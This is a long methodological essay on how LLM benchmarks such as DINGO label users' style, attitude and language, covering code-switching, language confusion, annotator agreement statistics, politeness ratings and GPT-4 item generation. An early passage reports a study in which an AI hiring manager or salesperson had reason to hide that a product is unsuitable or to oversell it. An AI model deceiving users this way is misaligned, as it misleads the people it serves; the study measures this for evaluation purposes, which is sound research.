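Real personalities may not have the same effects as simulated ones. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, studied situations in which the AI and the user want partly different things. In some, a job candidate negotiates salary and a start date with an AI hiring manager. In others, the AI has a reason to hide something, such as the fact that a product is unsuitable. They ran 2,000 simulations, then put 290 people through the same scenarios.

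In the simulated job negotiations, the candidate's personality had the strongest effects. Agreeable candidates, for instance, negotiated worse deals. With real people, the AI's characteristics mattered more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. When the AI had a reason to oversell a product, showing its reasoning lowered its truthfulness score in the simulations but raised it in conversations with people. However, a language model assigned the scores in both cases.

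The human results provide little evidence about agreeableness, since 265 of the 290 participants scored high on it. Extraversion allows a fairer comparison, with 118 participants scoring high and 172 low, and it still had only moderate effects on the negotiations with people. This suggests that a model told to play a personality can exaggerate that personality's influence. However, Cohen and colleagues used only GPT-4o to play the users and did not study impatience.

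Simulated users with no assigned trait tend to err in the opposite direction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found them more polite and less accusatory than people doing the same tasks, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The size of a drop such as GPT-5's could therefore reflect an overly easy baseline as well as an exaggerated trait. To measure how time pressure affects real conversations, a tester could give people the same retail tasks with and without a short deadline, and record what they tell the agent and how they say it.

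## Language: which languages a request uses and which the answer should use

DINGO's remaining label for wording lists all the languages in a conversation. Gu and colleagues chose a list because users often switch languages partway through. If a user starts in English and continues in Chinese, the label includes both.

The list doesn't show who used each language. "English, Korean" could mean that the user wrote in English and the model replied in Korean, or the other way round. The list also doesn't show whether the user switched languages between messages or mid-sentence. Most seriously, it doesn't record which language the answer should be in. In DINGO's project manager example, the user writes "Please write in English", which is a constraint on the answer, but the list would be just "English" with or without that sentence.

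### Three cases with two languages

A request about a Spanish text, a mixed Hindi-English message and a translation request show how much the list can hide:

| Request | DINGO's list | Language of the instruction | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the writer's main argument?", followed by a Spanish article | English, Spanish | English | English |
| "Correct the grammar in this article", followed by the same article | English, Spanish | English | Spanish |
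| "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" | Hindi, English | Hindi with one English word | Hindi, probably in Latin letters |
| "Translate 'Where is the station?' into French" | English, French | English | French |

The two requests about the Spanish article have the same list, but they need answers in different languages.

The Hindi-English message comes from *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) and asks what the user has to do to get a loan. Linguists call this mixing code-switching, and they call the language that supplies the grammar, here Hindi, the matrix language. The user also types Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, its usual script, and DINGO's list has no way to record that. Annotators might disagree about which languages to list, since some would count "loan" as a word that Hindi has borrowed.

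In the translation request, French is part of the task, because changing "French" to "German" would make every previously right answer wrong. The request itself is written entirely in English, and only the model's reply is in French. A French speaker could ask for the same translation in French, which would change the wording but not which answers are right.

A tester could avoid these problems by recording the language of the instruction, the language of any pasted text and the language the answer should be in.

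### Why a lower score is hard to interpret

Translating a request usually changes which answers are acceptable, because a Hindi request normally calls for a Hindi reply, whereas adding "please" changes little besides the tone. Two translations of a prompt therefore differ in more than wording. Naming the same answer language in both removes this difference, but several others remain.

What a model knows can depend on the language of the request. Training data has long been weighted towards English. A language classifier labelled about 96% of the prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, as English. Newer models learn from more varied data, but gaps remain. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) compared three models on matched facts in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. All three made things up substantially more often in Hindi and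 in the mixture than in English. A model can therefore understand a Hindi request perfectly and still get the answer wrong.

Languages also differ in how a model splits them into tokens. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen3, an open model from China, by script. Latin script has 94,666, Chinese and Japanese have 27,658, and all other scripts, including Arabic, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Korean, share 19,257. A word in a script with few tokens tends to break into more pieces, so a limit of 100 tokens may leave room for a full answer in English but not in Hindi.

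Finally, an answer's language may affect its score. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, gave five small open models 500 trivia questions in English. In one condition, they put a Hindi sentence before each question and told the model to ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B then used Devanagari in 58.2% of its answers. The scoring program looked for an exact match with an English answer, and the share of answers it counted as confidently wrong rose from 41.6% to 71.0%.

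Marwah and colleagues then read the answers in Devanagari. Of the 148 that replaced a correct English answer, 120 were still correct, such as "Oregon" in Devanagari letters. Counting these as correct lowers the error rate to 47.0%, so most of the apparent loss of knowledge came from the scoring. Answering in the wrong language was still a mistake, since a user who asks in English expects English. A benchmark therefore needs to score the choice of language separately from factual accuracy.

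### Multilingual tests of instruction following

Many multilingual benchmarks start from IFEval, but some of its checks don't work in every language. Chinese has no capital letters, for example, so it makes no sense to ask for a Chinese answer in capitals. In *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapted IFEval to 30 languages and criticised earlier sets, including Multi-IF, for relying on machine translation. For five languages, they compared a machine-translated version with one adapted to the local culture, and found that the machine-translated version understated accuracy by 7–22%.

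Adapted prompts match the originals less closely, though. In one of their examples, a request for a story about Thanksgiving becomes a request for a story about Diwali for Indian users. The new prompt is more natural, but no story that suits one prompt would suit the other. A tester has to choose between requests that match closely and requests that people would really make.

For *MAXIFE*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the same requests in every language. They combined 795 English questions with 1,667 instructions, such as a word limit or a tone, and translated everything into 22 other languages. They checked some instructions with programs adapted to each script, for instance to accept Bengali numerals, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the rest. GPT-4o averaged 84.9% in languages with plentiful data, 82.5% in a middle group and 71.2% in languages with little data, such as Zulu and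 Telugu.

GPT-4o also scored 89.6% in Swedish but 86.2% in English. Some of the instructions are probably easier to satisfy or check in Swedish, since the model is unlikely to understand Swedish better than English. Even careful translations may therefore differ in difficulty.

A second experiment separates reading a request from writing the answer. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the requests in English and had it answer in the other languages:

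| Languages | Request and answer in the same language | Request in English |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful data | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| Middle group | 58.7% | 67.0% |
| Little data | 31.5% | 52.7% |

Writing the requests in English cut the gap between the top and bottom groups from 36.5 points to 15.9. The language of the request therefore accounted for more than half of the original gap, and the rest probably reflects the difficulty of writing or scoring the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so the experiment's design is more useful today than its scores.

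For newer models, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicIFEval*, provide 321 prompts in English and 14 languages of the Indian subcontinent. Native speakers checked the translations. The scores are the percentage of prompts for which the model met every constraint:

| Model | English | Hindi | Sanskrit | Average of the 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.0 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
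| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 80.4 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9 | 88.8 | 70.1 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 79.4 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 53.6 | 32.4 | 38.2 |

The gap between languages is small for the strongest models in the larger languages, but very large for small open models. GPT-5's scores in English and Hindi differ by 2.2 points, or seven prompts.

Part of the gap comes from how Jayakumar and colleagues handled prompts that ask for capital letters. They added "Respond in English." to the start of these prompts before translating them, so that the constraint still made sense. An English prompt already implies an English answer, but in the Hindi version the instruction is an extra constraint that conflicts with the language around it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between Hindi and English was 0.28 on these prompts, compared with 0.11–0.16 on other kinds of constraint.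 Some models replied in the language of the prompt, and others replied in English but didn't use capitals.

### Answers in the wrong language

Researchers call it language confusion when a model answers in a language the user didn't want. The Language Confusion Benchmark tests for this in 15 languages. As *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) describes it, some prompts are in the target language and others are in English but ask for an answer in the target language. An answer passes only if every line is in the right language.

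Strong models rarely make this mistake when the right language is clear. On a translation test, Zhang and colleagues found stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of GPT-5-Chat's answers and stray Latin letters in 0.67%. Claude Sonnet 4's answers had no stray Chinese or Japanese characters, and 0.35% had stray Latin letters. For Qwen3 235B, the rates were 2.27% for Chinese or Japanese characters and 5.07% for Latin letters.

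They also found a partial cause. A model picks its next token by comparing a vector *h*, which represents the text so far, with a vector *e* for each token in its vocabulary. The token's score is

‖*h*‖ ‖*e*‖ cos *θ*

where ‖ ‖ is a vector's length and *θ* is the angle between the two vectors. The angle reflects how well the token fits, but a long *e* also raises a positive score. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the longest 5% of vectors, compared with 0.14% of tokens from the less common scripts. A Chinese token can therefore beat a Hebrew one that fits slightly better. This can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors.

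Models do much worse when they have to infer the answer language. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 real chats that mix Korean and English and found that only 45 state the desired answer language. They then wrote test prompts, such as an English question about warm-up sets that contains two Korean nouns. Native speakers of both languages agreed that they would expect answers to these questions in the matrix language, which is English in this example.

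With Korean grammar and English nouns, the models answered in Korean over 99% of the time. With English grammar and Korean nouns, they often answered in Korean too. The table shows how often they answered in English, first without guidance and then with a system prompt (standing directions to the model) that told them to use the matrix language:

| Model | No guidance | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
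| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% |

All five models almost always used the right language when the prompt named it, so they can write in that language but misidentify which one the user wants when the prompt doesn't name it. They seem to rely on superficial clues. A model was more likely to answer in Korean if the prompt had a larger share of Korean characters or ended with a Korean word.

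Oh and colleagues also tested requests in one language about a text in the other, like the questions about the Spanish article. Pass rates ranged from 57.9% to 68.0%.

However, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* that the right language for an answer depends on how well the user knows each language, as well as on the matrix language. Suppose an English speaker with limited Korean writes a Korean sentence with a few English nouns. Oh and colleagues would expect an answer in Korean, while Jang and colleagues would expect one in English. Jang and colleagues wrote earlier conversations that reveal the user's difficulties, for instance through requests for simpler explanations. Only 2.0% of the answers that EXAONE 3.5, a small Korean model, gave to such users were suitable by this standard.

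The standard is debatable. When 25 Korean-English bilinguals chose suitable answers for these imaginary users, 70.6% of their choices matched the standard. Unless the user names a language, then, the benchmark designer partly decides which answer language counts as correct.

### Prompts that mix languages

Other experiments test whether mixing languages makes the answers themselves worse. Das and colleagues took 700 items from seven tasks, including word problems and sentiment analysis, and mixed English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil at three levels. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.7% on the English versions, 63.4% with the lightest mixing and 61.2% with the heaviest.

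These figures need some caution because three different models have identical scores in every column, which suggests a copying error. The sample prompts also state the task in English and mix languages only in the material to work on, such as a review to classify, so they provide little evidence about mixed-language instructions. One sample maths problem, supposedly at the middle level, is entirely in English.

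*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) covers 16 language pairs and reports a similar average drop of about 11% on question answering. Both studies found that mixing languages hurts performance, but heavier mixing went with smaller losses in this study and slightly larger ones in Das and colleagues' study. A heavily mixed sentence may be easier if it is close to ordinary Hindi and harder if the switches fall in odd places, so a count of foreign words is probably too crude a measure.

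### Dialect and non-native writing

A list of languages can't record variation within a language. DINGO would label a message "English" whether the user came from Glasgow, Lagos or Mumbai. An Indian user who asks for an email to "prepone" a meeting wants the meeting moved earlier, and a model that doesn't know the word may do the wrong thing. This gap in vocabulary would be much like the gaps in knowledge between languages.

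A fluent writer and a learner who asks "How I can make this letter more short?" also get the same language label. As with spelling, correcting the grammar gives a matched prompt, as long as the answer doesn't need to suit a learner. A tester could record dialect and fluency separately, though annotators would often have to guess both from a line or two of text.

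## Labelling the seed conversations

Before GPT-4 could imitate the ShareGPT conversations, Gu and colleagues had to label all 7,265 of them. Anyone who labels wording has to make the same basic decisions. This is how DINGO handles each one:

| Decision | DINGO |
|---|---|
| What gets a label | A whole conversation, cut off at 2,048 tokens |
| How many labels | One style, one attitude and a list of languages |
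| Categories or a scale | Categories |
| A neutral value | None |
| A rule for conversations that fit two labels | None reported |
| Who assigns the labels | Not reported |

The cut-off matters for attitude, since a user who loses patience late in a long conversation may do so after the text ends.

Gu and colleagues write that they sorted the tasks by hand, but they say very little about how they labelled the wording. They don't report the number of annotators, the annotators' training, how often the annotators agreed, or how many conversations received each label. The paper has no appendix, and the front page of its code repository has no annotation guide. The paper's six human experts graded models' answers, not users' wording.

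The labels may still be good, but readers can't check them or tell whether impatient users make up 20% of the seeds or 1%. A label that is rare among the seeds will probably be rare in the test too, because GPT-4 worked from randomly chosen seeds.

### Agreement beyond chance

The usual check is to have two people label the same conversations independently and count how often they agree. This can be misleading when one label is very common. Suppose two annotators label 100 conversations, and each chooses command for 90, polite for 8 and impatient for 2:

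| | Second annotator: command | Second annotator: polite | Second annotator: impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: command | 84 | 5 | 1 |
| First annotator: polite | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| First annotator: impatient | 1 | 0 | 1 |

They agree on 84 + 3 + 1 = 88 conversations, which sounds good. But two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on

0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02² = 0.8168

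or about 82%, without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*) = (0.88 − 0.8168)/(1 − 0.8168) ≈ 0.345

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the three labels had been equally common, 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.82.

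The low kappa reflects real disagreement about the rarer labels. Of the 13 conversations that at least one annotator labelled polite, only three were labelled polite by both. A model's score with "polite users" would therefore depend heavily on whose labels the tester used.

Such lopsided labels are plausible. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing Werewolf, a party game in which players accuse each other of being werewolves. They found that 88% of the remarks that could threaten another player's face were not softened at all.

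Kappa is also unstable when a label is rare. If the second annotator changed one of the five disputed conversations from command to polite, kappa would rise from 0.345 to 0.425. Raw agreement, in turn, depends on how common each label is. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), GPT-4o mini judged whether chats had completed the user's task, and two researchers checked 300 of them, 100 from each of the model's three labels. One researcher agreed with the model on 52% and the other on 39%. The paper estimates that these figures would rise to 72% and 81% if the labels had their natural frequencies. A useful report therefore gives raw agreement, kappa and the frequency of each label.

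Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, two related measures that appear below, both allow more than two annotators. Alpha also works for ratings on a scale. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

### Messages or conversations, one label or several

Labelling whole conversations requires fewer labels than labelling each message, but one doubtful message can decide the label for the whole conversation. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compares a model's labels with the lead author's for online workers' use of ChatGPT. Kappa was 0.708 for whether a single exchange gave the worker usable help. It fell to 0.626 for whole tasks, where one helpful exchange was enough to mark the task as helped.

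A single label works poorly when a conversation mixes several things. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a model labelled each message as asking, doing or expressing, and the most common label became the conversation's label. In a check of 194 conversations, people agreed with only 35% of the model's "expressing" labels. Many of the rejected labels were for questions or requests in which the user also revealed something personal, which the scheme could record only as "expressing".

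*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) allows a secondary label. A model's agreement with the two authors was 0.70 and 0.59 on primary labels alone, and 0.70–0.81 when overlaps with secondary labels also counted. Some of that increase is automatic, because two labels give two chances to match, but the paper also points to overlap between categories such as emotional validation and caring.

A neutral value also means annotators don't have to choose an attitude for a text that shows none. Without it, two careful annotators could label the same plain question with different attitudes. *Towards automatic identification of linguistic politeness in Hindi texts* (2021) describes a collection of about 26,000 online comments labelled as neutral, appropriate, polite or impolite. Its two annotators first labelled the same 150 texts to check that they understood the categories the same way.

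A rule for ties would also raise agreement, but not necessarily accuracy. If the rule were "choose polite whenever the message contains *please*", annotators would hardly ever disagree. But the most polite cook in the experiment by Elsweiler and colleagues never used the word, so annotators following the rule would miss that cook's politeness.

### Politeness on a scale

The best-known politeness dataset, often called the Stanford Politeness Corpus, has ratings on a scale instead of categories. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) collected ratings for 10,957 requests from Wikipedia's editors and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Five people rated each request by moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had sent it by email. All the raters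 lived in the United States, answered questions about their language background, and did a paraphrasing exercise to show that they read carefully.

Some people are more generous than others, so the researchers adjusted each rating *x* using that rater's own mean *m* and standard deviation *s*:

*z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s*

The adjustment sets each rater's average to 0, whether the rater is generous or strict. The politeness score is the mean of the five adjusted ratings.

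They then divided the requests into quarters by score and checked how often all five raters had moved the slider in the same direction:

| Requests | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Least polite quarter | 62% | 37% |
| Second quarter | 8% | 4% |
| Third quarter | 3% | 6% |
| Most polite quarter | 51% | 46% |

Random scores gave less than 20% in every quarter. People recognise obvious courtesy and obvious rudeness fairly well, but they rarely all agree about anything in between. Part of this pattern comes from the averaging, since requests that divide the raters tend to end up in the middle. Even so, it is a reason to be careful with any scheme that sorts every message into one of two classes. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reused the data as a two-class task and listed an alpha of only 0.38 for Wikipedia and 0.26 for Stack Exchange.

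The ratings also show that single words are poor guides to politeness. Wikipedia requests with "please" mid-sentence averaged 0.49, well above the overall mean of 0. Those with "please" at the start averaged −0.30, probably because it usually introduced a direct command, as in "Please do not remove warnings". Gu and colleagues labelled DINGO's "please explain this question step by step" polite, but it is closer to the second kind.

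Adjusting for generosity doesn't settle whose judgement to use. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had 506 people rate 3,718 work emails from 1 to 5. The raters matched the US population in age, sex and race. Their alpha was 0.43, and some of the disagreement followed their backgrounds. The table shows how much each group's ratings differed for the same email, after accounting for the other characteristics:

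| Raters | Compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–25 | +0.305 |
| Black | Asian | +0.192 |
| White | Asian | +0.060 |
| Women | Men | −0.042 |
| College degree | High school | −0.145 |
| Graduate degree | High school | −0.135 |

Each difference is small, but they can add up. By these estimates, a Black rater in their early fifties who left education after high school would score an email about 0.63 points higher than a 20-year-old Asian rater with a graduate degree. For comparison, when other participants rewrote emails to sound more polite, the average score rose from 2.8 to 3.6.

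High agreement within a small team is therefore not enough. If all the annotators are young graduates, they may agree with each other and still find messages less polite than most people would.

### Several labels for one message

Researchers who label dialogue acts (what a speaker does by saying something) have long had to deal with messages that combine several acts. Their international standard is ISO 24617-2. ISO confirmed the current edition (ISO, 2020) in May 2026.

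The standard applies labels to functional segments, which are stretches of speech or text that do something in the conversation. *Automatic Recognition of the General-Purpose Communicative Functions defined by the ISO 24617-2* (2020) lists nine dimensions from the first edition, including social obligations, feedback, the task, taking turns and correcting oneself. The single message "Thanks, that's clear. Now shorten it" involves three of them, because it thanks the model (social obligations), reports that the user has understood (feedback) and makes a request (the task). Annotators can also add qualifiers for how certain the speaker is, whether an act is conditional or partial, and what feeling it expresses.

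*The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition* (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2020) describes its dimensions as independent, so researchers can add or remove one without changing the rest. The second edition adds one for managing contact. DINGO's three attitudes are not independent in this way. Within each ISO dimension, labels run from general to specific, so experts can make fine distinctions while beginners and programs use broader labels.

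However, the standard mainly records what a message does, so it isn't a ready-made scheme for labelling wording. For example, "Summarise this" and "Could you summarise this?" are worded differently, but both make a request. Bunt and colleagues had not decided whether to add a dimension for managing relationships between people. They handle emotions through optional plug-ins, partly because researchers can't agree on a list of emotions.

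Dividing messages into segments also takes a lot of work. *Mapping the Dialog Act Annotations of the LEGO Corpus* (2016) describes it as a complex task even when people do it by hand. A compromise that takes less work is to label whole messages but allow several labels for each.

### Language models as annotators

Labelling thousands of messages by hand is slow, so a tester today would probably use a language model for most of the work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides encouraging evidence for this approach. The three researchers independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and gave 13 models the same texts and written rules. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against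 them. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' average fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

People and models also had trouble with the same texts, which suggests that the texts or rules were often unclear. The worst human result was on emotive rhetoric, one of the tasks closest to labelling tone. The three people agreed 53% of the time, and their alpha was −0.022, slightly worse than chance. They had no practice round, so trained annotators might have done better.

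Better rules can greatly improve agreement. For a task about whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. The human labellers' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, though practice may explain some of the improvement because they were labelling the same texts for a second time. Several recent models reached 0.54–0.64, but two small, older models got worse with the longer rules.

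Studies closer to DINGO's labels are less consistent:

- Li and colleagues had a recent model identify politeness strategies. Its kappa was 0.88 on 43 remarks about which two researchers already agreed, which excludes the hardest cases. On 135 examples from Zhao and Hawkins, it was 0.59. The model recognised all 31 bald remarks but only one of 14 hints. Li and colleagues point out that the human annotators of those examples knew what the speaker really thought, which the model did not.
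- Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label user messages as collaborative or directive, a distinction close to DINGO's polite and command. They describe the model's agreement with people as "fair" and people's agreement with each other as "moderate". By the usual convention, these words mean 0.21–0.40 and 0.41–0.60.
- *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses separate yes-or-no labels for messages, and annotators saw the three messages before each one. Human agreement was 0.613, and the model's agreement with the human majority was 0.566.

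The human labels are not always a reliable standard either. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), agreement between people on evaluative language never exceeded an alpha of 0.38. On every type of evaluation, the models agreed with the senior researcher more often than the students did.

Even fairly accurate labels can lead to a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues had 18 models label data for 37 tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, more often because the labels hid a real difference than because they created a false one. Conclusions were no more reliable for tasks on which people agreed more. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rate may be lower now. The same risk applies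 to a question such as "Do models do worse with impatient users?", because mislabelling users could hide an effect.

A tester therefore still needs some human labels. A random sample shows how often the model is wrong overall, but it may contain very few rare cases. If 2% of messages are impatient, a sample of 200 would contain about four. For two sensitive labels, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* manually reviewed every message that the model flagged, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. This removes false alarms but doesn't find the messages that the model missed. To find those, the tester could look at messages on which several models disagree, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend for finding difficult cases.

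### Three conversations relabelled

A revised scheme could replace DINGO's style and attitude labels with yes-or-no questions about each user message. Annotators would see the earlier messages and replies, and could answer yes to any number of these questions:

| Feature | Answer yes if the user... |
|---|---|
| Imperative | States the main request as an imperative, such as "Summarise this" |
| Polite marker | Says please or thanks, apologises, or uses a form such as "could you" |
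| Hostility | Insults, mocks or threatens the model |
| Time pressure | Asks for speed or mentions a deadline |
| Role for the model | Gives the model a part to play |
| Role for the user | Takes a part to play |
| Own view | Offers an answer or opinion on the question |
| Doubt | Questions one of the model's earlier answers |
| New condition | Adds a fact or requirement to an earlier request |

A plain message is labelled "no" for polite marker, hostility and time pressure, so the scheme needs no neutral value. It needs no rule for ties either, because a message can have any combination of features. The scheme records language separately from the yes-or-no questions, with one entry each for the instruction, any pasted text and the expected answer.

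Here is how the scheme would apply to three invented conversations, each with two user messages:

| Conversation | User message | Features marked yes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | "Could you please check this proof? My class starts in ten minutes." | Polite marker, time pressure |
| Proof | "I think step 3 is wrong." | Own view, doubt |
| Hotel | "You're a travel agent and I'm a customer. Find me a hotel in Lima." | Imperative, role for the model, role for the user |
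| Hotel | "Under $100 a night. Hurry up!" | Time pressure, new condition |
| Translation | "What does *saudade* mean?" | None |
| Translation | "Thanks. Agora em português." | Polite marker, new condition |

The first message in the proof conversation is both polite and impatient, but DINGO's annotators would have to choose one label. Annotators also need to see the model's replies, because the second message counts as doubt only if the model has just said that the proof is correct. If the model had not yet commented on step 3, the user would be offering a view without questioning an answer.

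The hotel conversation would probably get "role-play" as its style, but its attitude changes from "command" to "impatient". Labelling each message shows when the attitude changed, so a tester could check whether the change followed a poor answer. "Hurry up!" is an imperative, but the main request is for a cheaper hotel, so the message is labelled "no" for imperative. Without the words "main request" in the definition, two annotators could easily disagree.

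In the translation conversation, the first message is a plain question, so under DINGO's scheme a single "Thanks" might get the whole conversation labelled polite. The Portuguese sentence means "Now in Portuguese", so it changes the language of the required answer as well as the language of the instruction. DINGO would list English and Portuguese. The revised scheme would record English for the first instruction and its answer, a mixture of English and Portuguese for the second instruction, and Portuguese for the second answer.

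Answering nine questions per message takes more work than making two choices per conversation. If each of DINGO's 7,265 seeds had two user messages, annotators would make about 131,000 yes-or-no decisions. A model could make most of them, and people could check a random sample, plus every message flagged for a rare feature such as hostility.

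## From labels to test prompts

Gu and colleagues had GPT-4 write new test conversations in imitation of the labelled ShareGPT ones. They didn't test on the ShareGPT conversations themselves because developers had already trained several models on ShareGPT, including Vicuna, one of the families in their experiments. A model trained on a conversation may repeat the reply it learned, so a good score would be weak evidence of how it handles a new request. They used GPT-4 rather than human writers because they thought people would struggle to switch between styles, attitudes and languages, and to think of many different requests for a task as narrow as grammar-based rewriting.

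### How GPT-4 writes an item

For each of the most specific tasks in DINGO's tree, such as algebraic equation problems, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw two labelled seed conversations at random, as examples.
2. Pick a target style, attitude and language at random from the labels of those two examples. The style can come from one and the attitude from the other.
3. For mathematics, reasoning and some coding tasks, add a question from an older dataset, which the new item has to ask.
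4. Give GPT-4 a description of the job, both examples with their labels, the target labels and any added question, and have it write two candidate conversations.
5. Have GPT-4 decide which candidate fits the requirements better, or declare a tie, and give its reasons.
6. Measure how much the better candidate overlaps with each item already in the dataset, and reject it if the highest overlap is 0.6 or more.

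Mixing the labels of two seed examples is meant to stop GPT-4 from copying either one too closely. In the paper's example, one seed is a request about how long a gas canister will last, labelled concise and command. The other gives the model the role of a maths teacher and is labelled role-play and polite. The target labels combine command from the first seed with role-play from the second. The added question, about how much money Ronnie and Rissa were given, comes from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-4 wrote "Act as a helpful math assistant to answer this question", followed by the problem.

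The added questions partly undo the precaution against testing models on their training data. GSM8K and the other sources are public datasets, and most of them appeared well before the models that Gu and colleagues tested. If the plain version of a question was in a model's training data, the model could do better on that version because it had memorized the answer. This might explain some of the gap in performance between the plain questions and DINGO's versions, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the more varied wording.

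Having GPT-4 choose between two candidates is also a weak check, because it picks the better one even if both miss the target attitude, and because it is judging its own writing. Gu and colleagues don't report how often the finished items matched their target labels, and the published items appear to lack labels, which makes the match rate hard for anyone else to check.

GPT-4 writes both sides of each conversation, but a tester following the repository's instructions uses the tested model's replies in place of GPT-4's. The user's later messages can therefore respond to something the tested model never wrote. Suppose GPT-4 writes a geometry conversation in which the user says "I think there are two points of intersection" after a reply that found only one. If the tested model finds both, the user's message agrees with the model instead of correcting it, and the item no longer tests how the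 model responds to a correction.

### Why the overlap filter removes matched prompts

The overlap measure in the last step, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual score is

2*L*/(*m* + *n*)

"Summarise this article in under 100 words" has seven words, and "Could you please summarise this article in under 100 words?" has ten. The longer prompt contains all seven words of the shorter one in the same order, so the score is 14/17, or 0.82, and DINGO would reject whichever came later.

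The filter keeps the test from filling up with near-copies, but those near-copies include the matched prompts a tester needs to measure the effect of wording. This also affects items built on older questions. The patient-teacher prompt described earlier uses the same Ronnie problem and opens "Act as a patient math teacher to answer this question step by step". The two openings alone score 0.70, and the identical problem after them raises the score further, so at most one of the two prompts could enter the dataset.

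DINGO's role-play and concise items therefore mostly contain different requests. If a model does worse on the role-play items, the cause may be the wording, or those requests may be harder. To avoid this ambiguity, a tester could compare each new request only with different requests, not with other wordings of the same one.

### What the sampling does to rare labels

The paper doesn't give the probability of picking a label from either example. Suppose that the two examples are independent and that each label is equally likely to come from either. Let *P*(*s*, *a*) be the share of seeds with style *s* and attitude *a*, and let *P*(*s*) and *P*(*a*) be the shares with that style and with that attitude.

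Half the time, the style and the attitude come from the same example, so the chance of getting *s* and *a* is *P*(*s*, *a*). The other half of the time they come from different examples, which are independent, so the chance is *P*(*s*)*P*(*a*). The probability that the target combines *s* and *a* is therefore

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = ½*P*(*s*, *a*) + ½*P*(*s*)*P*(*a*)

Adding this up over all the attitudes gives *Q*(*s*) = *P*(*s*), and adding up over the styles gives *Q*(*a*) = *P*(*a*). Each label is as common among the targets as among the seeds, so rare labels stay rare. Subtracting *P*(*s*)*P*(*a*) from both sides gives

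*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *P*(*s*)*P*(*a*) = ½[*P*(*s*, *a*) − *P*(*s*)*P*(*a*)]

The bracketed term measures how much more or less often the two labels occur together than chance would predict. The sampling halves this difference.

Gu and colleagues don't report how common each label is, so these figures are invented. Say that 10% of seeds are role-play, 5% are impatient, and only 0.1% are both, because people who set up a scene are rarely in a hurry. Then *Q* = ½ × 0.001 + ½ × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.003. Here is how that compares with two other ways of choosing the labels:

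| How the labels are chosen | Share that are role-play and impatient | Expected items out of 5,026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both from one seed | 0.1% | 5 |
| DINGO's mixture of two seeds | 0.3% | 15 |
| Style and attitude from separate seeds | 0.5% | 25 |

Whether tripling the combination is good depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to predict how a model will do with its actual users needs combinations at their natural rates, and should take both labels from one seed. Separating the effects of style and attitude requires the two labels to be independent. DINGO's mixture is halfway between natural rates and independence.

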